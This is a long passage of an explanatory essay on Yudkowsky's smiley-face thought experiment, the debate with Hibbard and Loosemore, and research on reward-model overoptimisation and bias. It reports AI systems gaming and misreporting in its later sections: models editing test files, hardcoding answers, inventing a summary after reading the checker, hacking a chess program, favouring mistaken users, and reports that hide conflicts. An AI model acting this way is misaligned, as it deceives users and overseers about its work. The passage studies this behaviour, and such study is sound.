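To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues calculated how far the answers had moved from what the language model originally produced. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 if they are identical. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and the true reward starts at 0, then the true reward follows these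 curves:

| Method | True reward | Distance *d* at the peak | Distance *d* at which the whole gain has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*) | *a*/2*b* | *a*/*b*, or 2 times the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | *d*(*a* − *b*·log *d*) | e^(*a*/*b* − 1) | e^(*a*/*b*), or about 2.7 times the peak distance |

*a* and *b* depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, *a* determines how quickly the answers improve at first, and *b* determines how soon further optimisation starts to make them worse. The last two columns follow from the formulas. Past the distance in the last column, the formulas imply that the optimised system does worse than the original system.

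The smaller reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward levels off and then falls, so the score can't be used to detect the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues connect the two numbers to the kinds of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant described. Ordinary noise in the reward model would reduce *a*, but it would not make the true reward fall as the score rose. They therefore think the reward model was mostly failing on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model could learn to favour length and keep favouring it long after extra length stopped helping.

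Larger reward models had smaller values of *b*, so they could take more optimisation before results got worse. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at about the same distance. It is mildly reassuring that the more capable system did not game the reward model sooner, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for systems able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

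They also estimated the benefit of periodically collecting new labels and retraining the reward model. If *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, their formula for reinforcement learning implies that *k* rounds move the peak *k* times further out and make it *k* times higher. This pattern must break down after some number of rounds, but it supports Hibbard's decision to let the recogniser keep learning.

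These curves follow the same pattern as the smiley face story, in which a machine does well and then goes wrong without any sign of it in its score. But here the decline is gradual, and the harm is worse answers to prompts. Developers could also stop at the peak if they had an independent measure of the true reward. Gao and colleagues had such a measure because they had defined the true reward themselves. With real people, the only equivalent is to keep asking them, and their judgement can also be wrong, as it was about the robot hand.

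### What has later work changed?

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons, but this does not avoid the problem. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. Penalising long answers changed the balance between optimisation and quality, but quality still declined, possibly by more. Smaller language models relied more on simple features such as length.

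Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the amount of training data affects the results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain is proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on the KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller holds the system back.

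The data limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. If the quality of the answers varies independently in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of them will be about σ√(2 log 2*M*) better than average, so no reward model trained on those comparisons can lead to a larger gain. Increasing *M* 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this ceiling only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

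Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over the same range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, while a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Growth remained slow when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

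Under this rule, optimising harder is only worthwhile if a developer has more comparisons to support it. The rule is less relevant to the smiley face scenario, because the calculation assumes that an answer nobody has compared is of average quality, which makes optimising too hard mostly a waste of effort. A galaxy of molecular smiley faces would be far worse than average, and the calculation does not cover cases like that.

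### What current reward models favour

Researchers can also test a reward model for features it wrongly favours, without optimising against the model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available reward models, four at or near the state of the art and an older one called DeBERTa.

A test for length bias compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with right answers in a short version (about 170 words) and a long one (about 480). The older model did no better than chance when the right answer was short but usually chose it when it was long, which suggests that the model was responding mainly to length. Several of the newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, penalised length enough to choose some short wrong answers over long right ones.

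All five models also favoured confident wording. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models favoured the one that sounded certain. A confident tone is a proxy for correctness because it often accompanies a right answer, but it is much easier to produce.

Fein and colleagues then tested whether the reward models favoured answers that agreed with the user. For each model, they used only questions it got right when the user expressed no opinion. They added a right or wrong suggestion from the user and measured how often the model favoured agreeing with it.

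| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong (ideally 0%) | Agrees when the user is right (ideally 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Even the best of the reward models gave a higher score to the answer that agreed with a mistaken user about a quarter of the time, on questions it could otherwise judge correctly. A language model trained on such scores could learn to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had this fault.

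The other biases were smaller or less regular. The position of the right answer in a list changed the results by 2% to 28%. The reward models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text written in the style of particular language models. This style bias accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how they ranked answers on average, but 4% to 16% for individual language models.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked into where such biases come from. They trained a small reward model 25 times on different portions of two collections of human preferences, so that each pair of answers was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. If the model gets a pair right much more often when it has trained on that pair, it has memorised the pair instead of learning a general rule that covers it.

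The reward models mostly memorised easy pairs, in which people strongly preferred one answer. Memorising the difficult cases and applying general rules to the easy ones would have worked better. In one collection, the results depended most on which of 21 language models had written each answer. This resembles the pneumonia network that identified which hospital an X-ray came from. Some language models give better answers than others, but a reward model that relies on their style will make mistakes when a good model gives a bad answer. In the other collection, the reward models memorised the preferences of people recruited in a second round.

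On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer answers and answers that did what the user asked. They often had to memorise the cases in which people had preferred a short answer or a refusal. The Waterbirds network also fitted the exceptions in its training data without learning to handle new ones.

Verhoeven and colleagues could test each pair only five times without training on it, so their estimates are noisy, and they measured associations, not causes. Their reward model had only 1 billion parameters, although a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

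This kind of bias is not yet gaming, because no system in these tests was trying to raise its score, but it shows how one probably would. Length, confidence and agreement are easier to produce than a better answer, just as a drawn smile is easier to produce than a happy person. However, a long, flattering answer is still an answer, and may be quite useful. None of these reward models appears to give high scores to anything as remote from its purpose as a molecular smiley face.

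### Judges that accept empty answers

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, asking them whether an answer is correct and using the verdict as a reward. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested such judges on "master keys", trivial responses that contain no solution to the problem. These responses led judges to accept wrong answers at rates as high as 80% to 90%, according to a survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). The judges included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4, as well as open models with 70 billion parameters or more.

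This is the result most like the smiley face scenario. A master key has nothing in common with a good solution and would not fool a person. It also takes almost no effort to produce, whereas finding a noise image requires a search through thousands of pixel values. A system rewarded by such a judge would have little reason to learn mathematics once it had tried one of these responses.

However, the highest rates apply to particular combinations of judge and response, and the judges date from 2024 and 2025. The weakness also appears fairly easy to reduce once it is known. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes two judges, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that resisted the master keys and still agreed well with other judges on ordinary answers. This fix is like showing the recogniser a molecular smiley face and labelling it "not a smile", and it works for fakes that people have already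 found.

### Learning about the evaluator

In most of these examples, a system could have benefited from a mistaken reward without representing the mistake. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that as systems become more capable, practice with harmless shortcuts can teach them a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. They describe four levels of reward hacking, which progress from surface features such as length to made-up reasoning, then to the weaknesses of a particular judge, and finally to the tests, logs or cameras that the judge depends on.

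Yudkowsky's machine combines the lowest and highest of these levels. It exploits a surface feature, the shape of a smile, by rearranging the world in front of the camera. The scenario doesn't require the machine to represent the difference between what its makers wanted and what the recogniser accepts, though a capable one might well do so.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how language models come to represent this difference during training. They trained seven open models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. Three planted weaknesses let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before the tests could fail, or altering the file that configures the tests. The researchers used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to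 check whether each program worked.

In the main experiment, the share of rewarded tests passed by programs from a 14-billion-parameter model rose to 86%. The share of complete tests passed peaked at 49% around step 100 of training, then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of solutions were hacks, meaning they passed at least 80% of the rewarded tests but less than 10% of the complete ones. The curves for the two pass rates look much like those that Gao and colleagues found.

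At regular intervals during training, Beigi and colleagues also showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might get past the tests without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the replies. The model became able to answer the three questions at about steps 27, 47 and 103 respectively, before frequent hacking began at about step 164. Its written reasoning during training left out about a third of the knowledge of exploits that the questions brought out.

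The replies also helped predict later behaviour. Some versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time but did well on the questions were hacking 37% of the time twenty steps later. Versions that started at 15% to 30% but did poorly on the questions were hacking only 25% of the time by then.

When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three weaknesses partway through training, the model moved to the one that remained. When they switched to rewarding it on the complete tests, hacking dropped from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%, while its performance on the questions stayed the same. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty tests, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 originally.

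In the smiley face scenario, the machine behaves well at first because it is too weak to produce fakes. Here the model behaved well because fakes no longer earned reward, though it could still make them. Watching its output would not have revealed this, which is a problem for anyone hoping to judge a system by its recent behaviour.

To test whether this knowledge contributed to hacking, Beigi and colleagues removed patterns in the model's internal activity that correlated with the three abilities. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while programming accuracy, measured separately, fell only from 61% to 59%. The removal also made ordinary failures more common, so they do not present it as a cure. Versions of the model that scored higher on the questions also gave more harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, although this was only a correlation.

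The experiments cover a single kind of task, and the researchers planted the weaknesses themselves, so hacks were probably easier to find than they would be elsewhere. The reward also came from tests that people had written, not from a learned recogniser. A system rewarded by a recogniser would have to discover by trial and error what the recogniser wrongly accepts, and these results do not establish whether it would become aware of those mistakes in the same way.

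## Would a more intelligent machine not see the mistake?

Many people share Hibbard's reaction to the molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he complained that Yudkowsky's machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. In an email of June 2006, he added that inconsistent assumptions "can be used to demonstrate anything". If he was right, the danger should shrink as machines improve, because any machine powerful enough to do great harm would be too clever to do it by mistake.

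### A clever machine with a dull recogniser

Hibbard argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build recognisers more accurate than people. He wrote that even the simple neural networks of 2006 could learn to tell smiley faces from human faces, and that face recognition systems were already identifying individuals in surveillance video.

Yudkowsky pointed out that telling two things apart is not the same as classifying them correctly. He also argued, in his 6 June email to Hibbard, that more computing power would not help. A tank classifier the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, would still have learned to detect clouds. He thought people call such a result stupid only because they compare it with what they wanted.

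He later reversed the tank story, so that the army wants to detect cloudy days and uses the same photographs and labels. A slightly different learning algorithm picks up on the tanks, and the researchers are dismayed that their network is too stupid to recognize cloudy days. Both networks fit every label, so a more intelligent learner checking its answers against the labels would find no mistake to correct.

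This is a good answer to the charge of stupidity, but intelligence might help in another way. Even if the labels did not settle the matter, a learner that knew about armies, photography and weather could guess that soldiers who had collected pictures of forests cared about tanks. So a lot depends on whether the recogniser can use what the rest of the machine knows.

In Hibbard's 2001 plan, greater intelligence would not correct the mistake, because the hard-wired recogniser stays the same while the rest of the machine learns about the world. The machine could understand people in detail and know that a curve of molecules isn't one, while the component that sets its reward still gives the curve a high score. Similarly, people who drink diet cola know it contains no sugar, but it still tastes sweet to them. The assumptions that Hibbard called contradictory concern different parts of the machine,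 so both can be true.

In Hibbard's 2004 plan, some learning processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people the system currently recognised. Others would learn how to act, reinforced by human happiness as the recogniser judged it.

Hibbard expected this to work because he believed that human brains learn by reinforcement, and people broadly agree about what counts as a human. He argued that if reinforcement learning could also produce a superintelligence, the superintelligence would classify things within the range of human opinion. In his view, Yudkowsky could make the smiley face argument only by showing that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence.

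That inference is weak because people share more than a way of learning. They also have similar bodies, brains with a shared evolutionary history and years of upbringing by other people, any of which might explain why they agree. The practical proposal is stronger because it rewards agreement directly. Yudkowsky objected that the machine would still have to recognise agreement, and might mistake tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" for it.

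Hibbard's wording partly guards against this, because only agreement from beings the system already recognises as human would count. If the early recogniser is right about who is human, real people will go on correcting it. If it wrongly admits something else, that thing's answers will also help determine who counts as human from then on. The design therefore needs a recogniser that is good enough at the start. It also needs people whose answers the machine has not manipulated, which is a separate problem.

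### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, extended Hibbard's objection to a family of scenarios. The nanny is a machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. Loosemore called the smiley face machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". He argued that both stories depend on what he named the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that once a machine has reached a conclusion, it never considers that its reasoning might be wrong.

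Loosemore argued that a very intelligent machine would know that many of its concepts have vague boundaries, that new information can overturn old beliefs, and that its estimates of probability contain errors. It would also know that it has to cut its calculations short, so a conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop. If its programmers protested that a plan was a terrible mistake, it should take the protest as evidence that its reasoning had failed. Loosemore thought the scenarios make sense only if the machine replies "I don't care". He concluded that a machine built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

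He also proposed a simple precaution. Programmers could add "checking code" that compares the machine's motives with what the programmers say they intended.

Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in the 2011 paper. He wrote that people imagine an AI as a ghost in the machine, a sensible agent that receives its code as instructions and can reject any that look silly. But the AI consists of its code, and it will find instructions silly only if its programmers or its training made it do so. He called checking code "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains.

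Loosemore found this odd. If the machine has to consult its programmers before acting, why does it rewire their brains before consulting them?

Yudkowsky and Loosemore had different rules in mind. A machine that maximises satisfaction can increase it by rewiring the programmers. But if the rule is to ask before doing anything, the machine must ask before it rewires anybody, and the programmers will refuse. Yudkowsky's example does not address that kind of rule, so Loosemore has a fair point. The programmers would still have to get the machine to treat the rule as a limit on its actions and apply it to actions they had not thought of. Yudkowsky doubted that they could do this reliably, since they could get the checking code wrong too.

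### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Yudkowsky's defenders answered Loosemore with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A superintelligence could predict exactly which of its plans would horrify its makers, but that prediction would change what it does only if its goal referred to what they want. The usual illustration is contraception. People understand that evolution gave them a sex drive because it led to children, yet many use contraceptives without feeling that they have made a mistake.

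The same point answers the argument from fallibility. A machine should doubt its conclusions, such as the belief that a certain arrangement of molecules will raise its score, but its goal is not one of those conclusions. If the programmers complain that the goal differs from the one they meant to give it, the machine can fully agree with them and still pursue the goal it has.

One proposal is to tell the machine to adopt better goals once it is intelligent enough to understand them. Defenders of the scenario reply that someone has to write this instruction into an earlier, less intelligent machine, in terms it can already follow, before there is a superintelligence to help write it. If those terms pick out the wrong thing, the later machine will understand the mistake but have no reason to correct it.

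Loosemore must assume that the machine is designed to interpret its goal using the same understanding it applies to everything else, so that evidence about what people meant changes what it pursues. Yudkowsky must assume the opposite, that learning about the world leaves the goal unchanged. Intelligence alone does not establish either assumption. Hibbard's recogniser fits Yudkowsky's assumption because it is hard-wired, so later learning does not change it.

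Loosemore thought the first kind of machine was much more likely. He contrasted logical machines, which have explicit goals and calculate how well each action serves them, with what he called swarm relaxation systems. In these, a huge number of simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, and no single unit contains the goal. He said that no working logical machine had general intelligence, while about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, human beings, did.

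In a later online discussion he argued that thousands of constraints would have to fail independently before such a system chose a monstrous plan. His opponents answered that the constraints need not fail at all, because some may outweigh others. Intelligent people have favoured forced sterilisation, for instance. The constraints may also not be independent. If a system learned them from the same examples, they may all be wrong about the same unfamiliar case, just as one picture can fool several image networks.

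### Language models get the easy cases right

When Loosemore wrote, neither side had a machine to test. Today's large language models look more like his swarm systems than his logical ones. Their knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own, and they usually interpret a vague request sensibly. He was right that general-purpose AI would not need explicit logic.

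About sixteen years after *Magical Categories* appeared, a critic of the essay asked a language model about the molecular smiley face and reported that it judged the case correctly. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim in the essay that the real difficulty of building a friendly AI is "one of communication", meaning that people could not convey the boundary of a category like "good" through training data. The boundary in his own example turned out to be fairly easy to convey through ordinary text.

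The test is still weak. The critic asked about the case in words, which is much easier than scoring whatever a camera might see. Molecular smiley faces are also a well-known example on the internet, so the model's training text may have included the essay and its answer. Nobody was using the model's verdicts as a reward or searching for an input that it would misjudge.

Another participant objected that a system trained to please human raters would give the right answer whatever its aims were, because raters like right answers. The critic's side replied that this assumes language models pursue high ratings. Training may instead leave them with habits that earned high ratings in the past, including a habit of judging such cases correctly. The model's answer fits both accounts, so it does not show which is correct.

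### The argument over GPT-4

A more careful version of the dispute took place in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. A critic of Yudkowsky's organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that its researchers should now consider the problem easier than they had before. He accepted that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he said they had also expected trouble with what they called value identification, which means producing an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is by human standards.

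One of his examples was Yudkowsky's story about somebody who wants their mother rescued from a burning building and asks a genie to increase her distance from its centre. The genie does so by throwing her out. Another was the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which a MIRI colleague had called fairly realistic as fictional AI goes. GPT-4 would not make either mistake. It also answers moral questions about as well as an average person, in words that anyone can read. The critic therefore thought that developers would soon be able to use a model's answers as the missing function. He added that getting a machine to care about the function was a separate task, which GPT-4 had not solved.

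Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what the machine prefers. On his account, the complexity of human wishes matters because the programmers have to get a complicated target into the machine's preferences and can go wrong at many points. The critic protested that he had never accused MIRI of expecting machines to misunderstand people.

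Another participant suggested that the two disagreed about how complicated the target now is. If a program can contain the line "ask GPT what is good", pointing a machine at human values takes only a short instruction. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues replied that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Supporters of the critic found the comparison unfair because a stranger would know little about the decision and could not keep up with the machine, while a language model could take part in every step of its reasoning.

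The critic seems right about the history, at least in part. *Magical Categories* does present the transmission of categories as the central problem, and Yudkowsky's colleague admitted that neither of them had foreseen such good language ability so early. But the critic's definition of value identification requires a function that a machine can *safely optimise*, and his only evidence is that GPT-4 judges ordinary cases well. A model can agree with people on ordinary cases and still give its highest score to something they would reject. Language models used as judges, including GPT-4's successor GPT-4o, have accepted responses that contained no answer. A powerful machine that consulted one of them about every plan would have good reason to look for plans that the judge would wrongly approve.

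Yudkowsky also would not use a model's predictions about moral talk to control a superintelligence. He would rather give it concepts such as a willingness to accept correction, which he thought a model would learn poorly from human text because people do not live by them. Others pointed out that people do write about these concepts.

### Does knowing make caring more likely?

A machine can understand a value without holding it, but understanding it may still make the machine more likely to hold it. Carlsmith defends this view in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human writing before the training that shapes their conduct, so those concepts are available when their motives form. Humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection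 could not have made them want it. This considerably weakens the comparison with contraception.

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, also thinks pessimists treat strange behaviour by AI systems as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. Fairly simple training has produced helpful behaviour that carries over reasonably well to situations outside the training data.

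He still suspects that the motives of current systems, insofar as they have any, are quite alien, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in machines smarter than people. But he thinks a machine that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can safely be more imperfect than one that reshapes the whole future according to its own values, as Yudkowsky's smiley face machine does.

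### Models that recognise a rule and break it

Researchers can now observe whether a system that understands what its user wants will act on it. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) summarises a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which leading models gamed their objective in 0.7% of runs on general tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks. Some of the models showed awareness that users did not want this. The paper also cites a test by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, hacked a chess program in 88% of runs when it faced a stronger opponent.

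Small independent projects got similar results. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes an engineering task on which o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction more specific to the situation reduced the number to three. In *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, o3 cheated the most of five models, often despite instructions not to.

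All these tests covered only a few kinds of task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a model can reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, it has to save summaries of a set of articles, but the file for one article is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the program that would check its work, saw that the program tested only the format, and invented a summary. Every model gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so the most and two Claude models the least.

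These experiments also give some idea of what happens as models become more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its instructions more often, by 32% to 170%. The six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort all gamed more at high effort, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

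Ambiguity could explain some of this, since a model may not be sure what its user would object to. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) looked at both what models said and what they did. They first gave seven models a series of workplace dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped to make the results look clean. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it in 200 dilemmas, including 100 in which the researchers told it to imagine human impulses such as stress and fear. It gave moral reasons for 88 of those 100 refusals.

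Ozer and Nti then had the models write 20 small programs. Each task came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a program for detecting palindromes had to ignore punctuation, but one test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the models to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and said they would accept the work when all the tests passed. A model counted as cheating if it edited the file or wrote a program that passed the contradictory test. Each model made 120 attempts.

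| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts in which the reasoning recognised the conflict | Cheating attempts in which the report explained it clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 0 |

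GPT-5.6 Sol thus gave excellent answers about shortcuts but took one in 86% of its attempts. A model's correct verdict on molecular smiley faces should offer little comfort, because a correct answer to a question is poor evidence of what the same model will do when it has to pass a test. However, the questions and the programming tasks were different, and a few models are not enough to measure how closely what models say matches what they do.

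The models identified the conflict between test and specification in their written reasoning in 97% of the cheating attempts. This does not show that they concluded the user would object, since the researchers had also said that the work must pass every test. By a stricter measure, the models described their own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating in 34% of these attempts. In 35% they considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice. Two language models judged the reasoning, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also under test, but a program checked whether the code itself cheated.

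Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 attempts that followed. The models may have been unsure which instruction mattered more, and obeyed once they knew. But that uncertainty does not explain why Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly reported the conflict to the user in 120 attempts. In 64 of those attempts, its report stated or implied that the program followed the specification.

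An added sentence does not always work so well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the exploit available in each setting. This almost ended the invalid sales but reduced exploitation much less in the coding tasks. They also point out that in ordinary use nobody knows every exploit in advance, so nobody can forbid them all by name. Hibbard's engineers would have the same trouble labelling every kind of false smile.

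Other researchers have looked for signs that models cheat deliberately. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes reasoning in which models state the rules of a game, dismiss the legitimate moves and then break the rules. A model that cheated once almost always cheated again in the same run, which accidental cheating would not explain.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories that did not mention cheating to find a pattern of activity inside three open models that tracks how badly a task is going. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated and in the turns before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but reducing it further made the model treat failed tests as passed. In another model the pattern was as strong in honest failures as in cheating, so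 it does not reliably predict cheating. Still, the Qwen result suggests that whether a model cheats can depend on something other than how well it understands the rules.

### Most of the time, models do what people mean

These studies mostly place models where cheating is easy or honest success is impossible, and the rates are much lower elsewhere. METR detected gaming in only 0.7% of runs on its general tasks. *Every Model Cheats* also cites the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which tested 13 models on tool-use tasks in a closed environment. The newest Claude models exploited none of the environment's weaknesses, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9%. Making the environment harder to exploit cut the rate by 87.7%.

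Even when the models cheated, they stayed close to the task. A program that passes a faulty test is, in a sense, something the user asked for, and it may work on nearly every other input. No model in these experiments pursued anything as remote from its instructions as a galaxy of smiley faces. But none of them had the power to, and Yudkowsky's machine also looked well behaved while it was weak.

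Cheating also does not simply rise or fall with ability. In the programming experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both highly capable models, behaved in nearly opposite ways under the same instructions. The two Claude models told the user about the contradictory test and left that test failing in 238 of their 240 attempts. A machine that sees the mistake can report it, but whether it does seems to depend on how its developers trained it. Developers do not publish enough about that training for outsiders to say what made the difference.

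## Would a perfect smile recogniser make the plan safe?

Suppose Hibbard's engineers built a recogniser that classified every smile as people would, including kinds nobody had anticipated. The machine would then be rewarded only for real smiles on real people, not for molecular smiley faces. The plan would still have two gaps. People smile when they are not happy, and a machine can make people happy by changing them into people who are easier to please.

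### Does a smile show that someone is happy?

Hibbard's plan uses smiles as a proxy for a feeling, and psychologists disagree about how good a proxy they are. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings to test the common belief that particular facial movements reveal particular emotions. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the paper lists four criteria an expression must meet before anyone can read a feeling from it, including reliability (the expression appears whenever a person has the feeling) and specificity (it rarely appears when they don't).

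Scowling is neither a reliable nor a specific sign of anger. In a release from the Waisman Center (2019), Barrett estimates that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. An angry person may instead cry or even smile, and people also scowl when they are concentrating.

Smiles probably indicate happiness more reliably than scowls indicate anger. *Professional actors demonstrate variability*, a 2021 study, analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. But the actors were performing, and people who rated the photographs changed their judgements when they could also read the scenario.

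Poor reliability and poor specificity would cause different problems for Hibbard's machine. If happy people often don't smile, the machine gets no reward for their happiness and may neglect them. If unhappy people often do smile, the machine is rewarded for those smiles too and has a reason to produce more of them.

Suppose people are happy 60% of the time, and smile in half of their happy moments and a tenth of their other moments. They then smile 34% of the time, and 88% of their smiles come from happy moments. Now suppose the machine makes people nervous about displeasing it, so that they smile politely in half of their unhappy moments too. They now smile 50% of the time, and the machine's reward has risen by almost half, although nobody is happier and the recogniser has made no mistakes. Only 60% of smiles now come from happy moments, the same as the share of happy moments overall, so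 a smile is no longer evidence of how a person feels.

Some later research found a closer link between facial expressions and feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) recorded people's reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average facial response to a video predicted the average reported feeling very accurately, and facial movements had largely the same meaning in all three places, although many expressions in Japan were subtler. But individuals varied a great deal, so while average responses are enough to find out whether a film is funny, they are much less useful for Hibbard's plan, in which the machine would look after each person as a mother looks after each child.

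*Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) describes studies in which people from indigenous populations labelled expressions in their own words and agreed with other cultures only on how pleasant and how intense a feeling was. This is only a limited problem for Hibbard, because his machine mostly needs to tell pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. The paper also suggests that cameras and statistical methods may pick up patterns that people miss. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, stress that people express emotion with the whole body and in context, which supports Hibbard's decision to include voices and body language.

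Better sensors would therefore narrow the gap, and engineers could also use information other than facial expressions. The textbook chapter *Happiness*, from AI Safety Book, describes a model that learned from people's ratings to score how good or bad a written scenario is for those involved. In a runaway train scenario, it gave −4.6 to pulling a lever so that the train hits one person, and −7.9 to letting the train hit three.

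However, nobody was trying to produce the expressions observed in the facial studies. A shop that orders its staff to smile at customers will get many smiles, but they will be poor evidence of how the staff feel.

### Happiness produced by altering people

In Yudkowsky's image of faces wired into permanent smiles, the machine alters people against their will, and the result isn't happiness. Even if engineers fixed the second problem by finding a perfect measure of happiness, the machine could still alter people against their will, for instance with a drug or an operation that made them delighted with whatever happened to them.

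The textbook calls this wireheading, a term that originally referred to stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through an electrode. Most people dislike the idea, even though it looks like an efficient way to improve every waking moment of their lives. One explanation is that things other than happiness also make a life go well, such as friendship, achievement, knowledge and the freedom to plan one's own life.

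Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might reject that explanation and see nothing wrong with the drug. Some ways of changing people are also welcome. A doctor who treats depression also makes it easier for a patient to be happy, and few people object, largely because the patient wants the treatment. So engineers can't solve this by forbidding the machine to change anybody. They would have to specify which changes are acceptable, and a measure of happiness doesn't contain that information.

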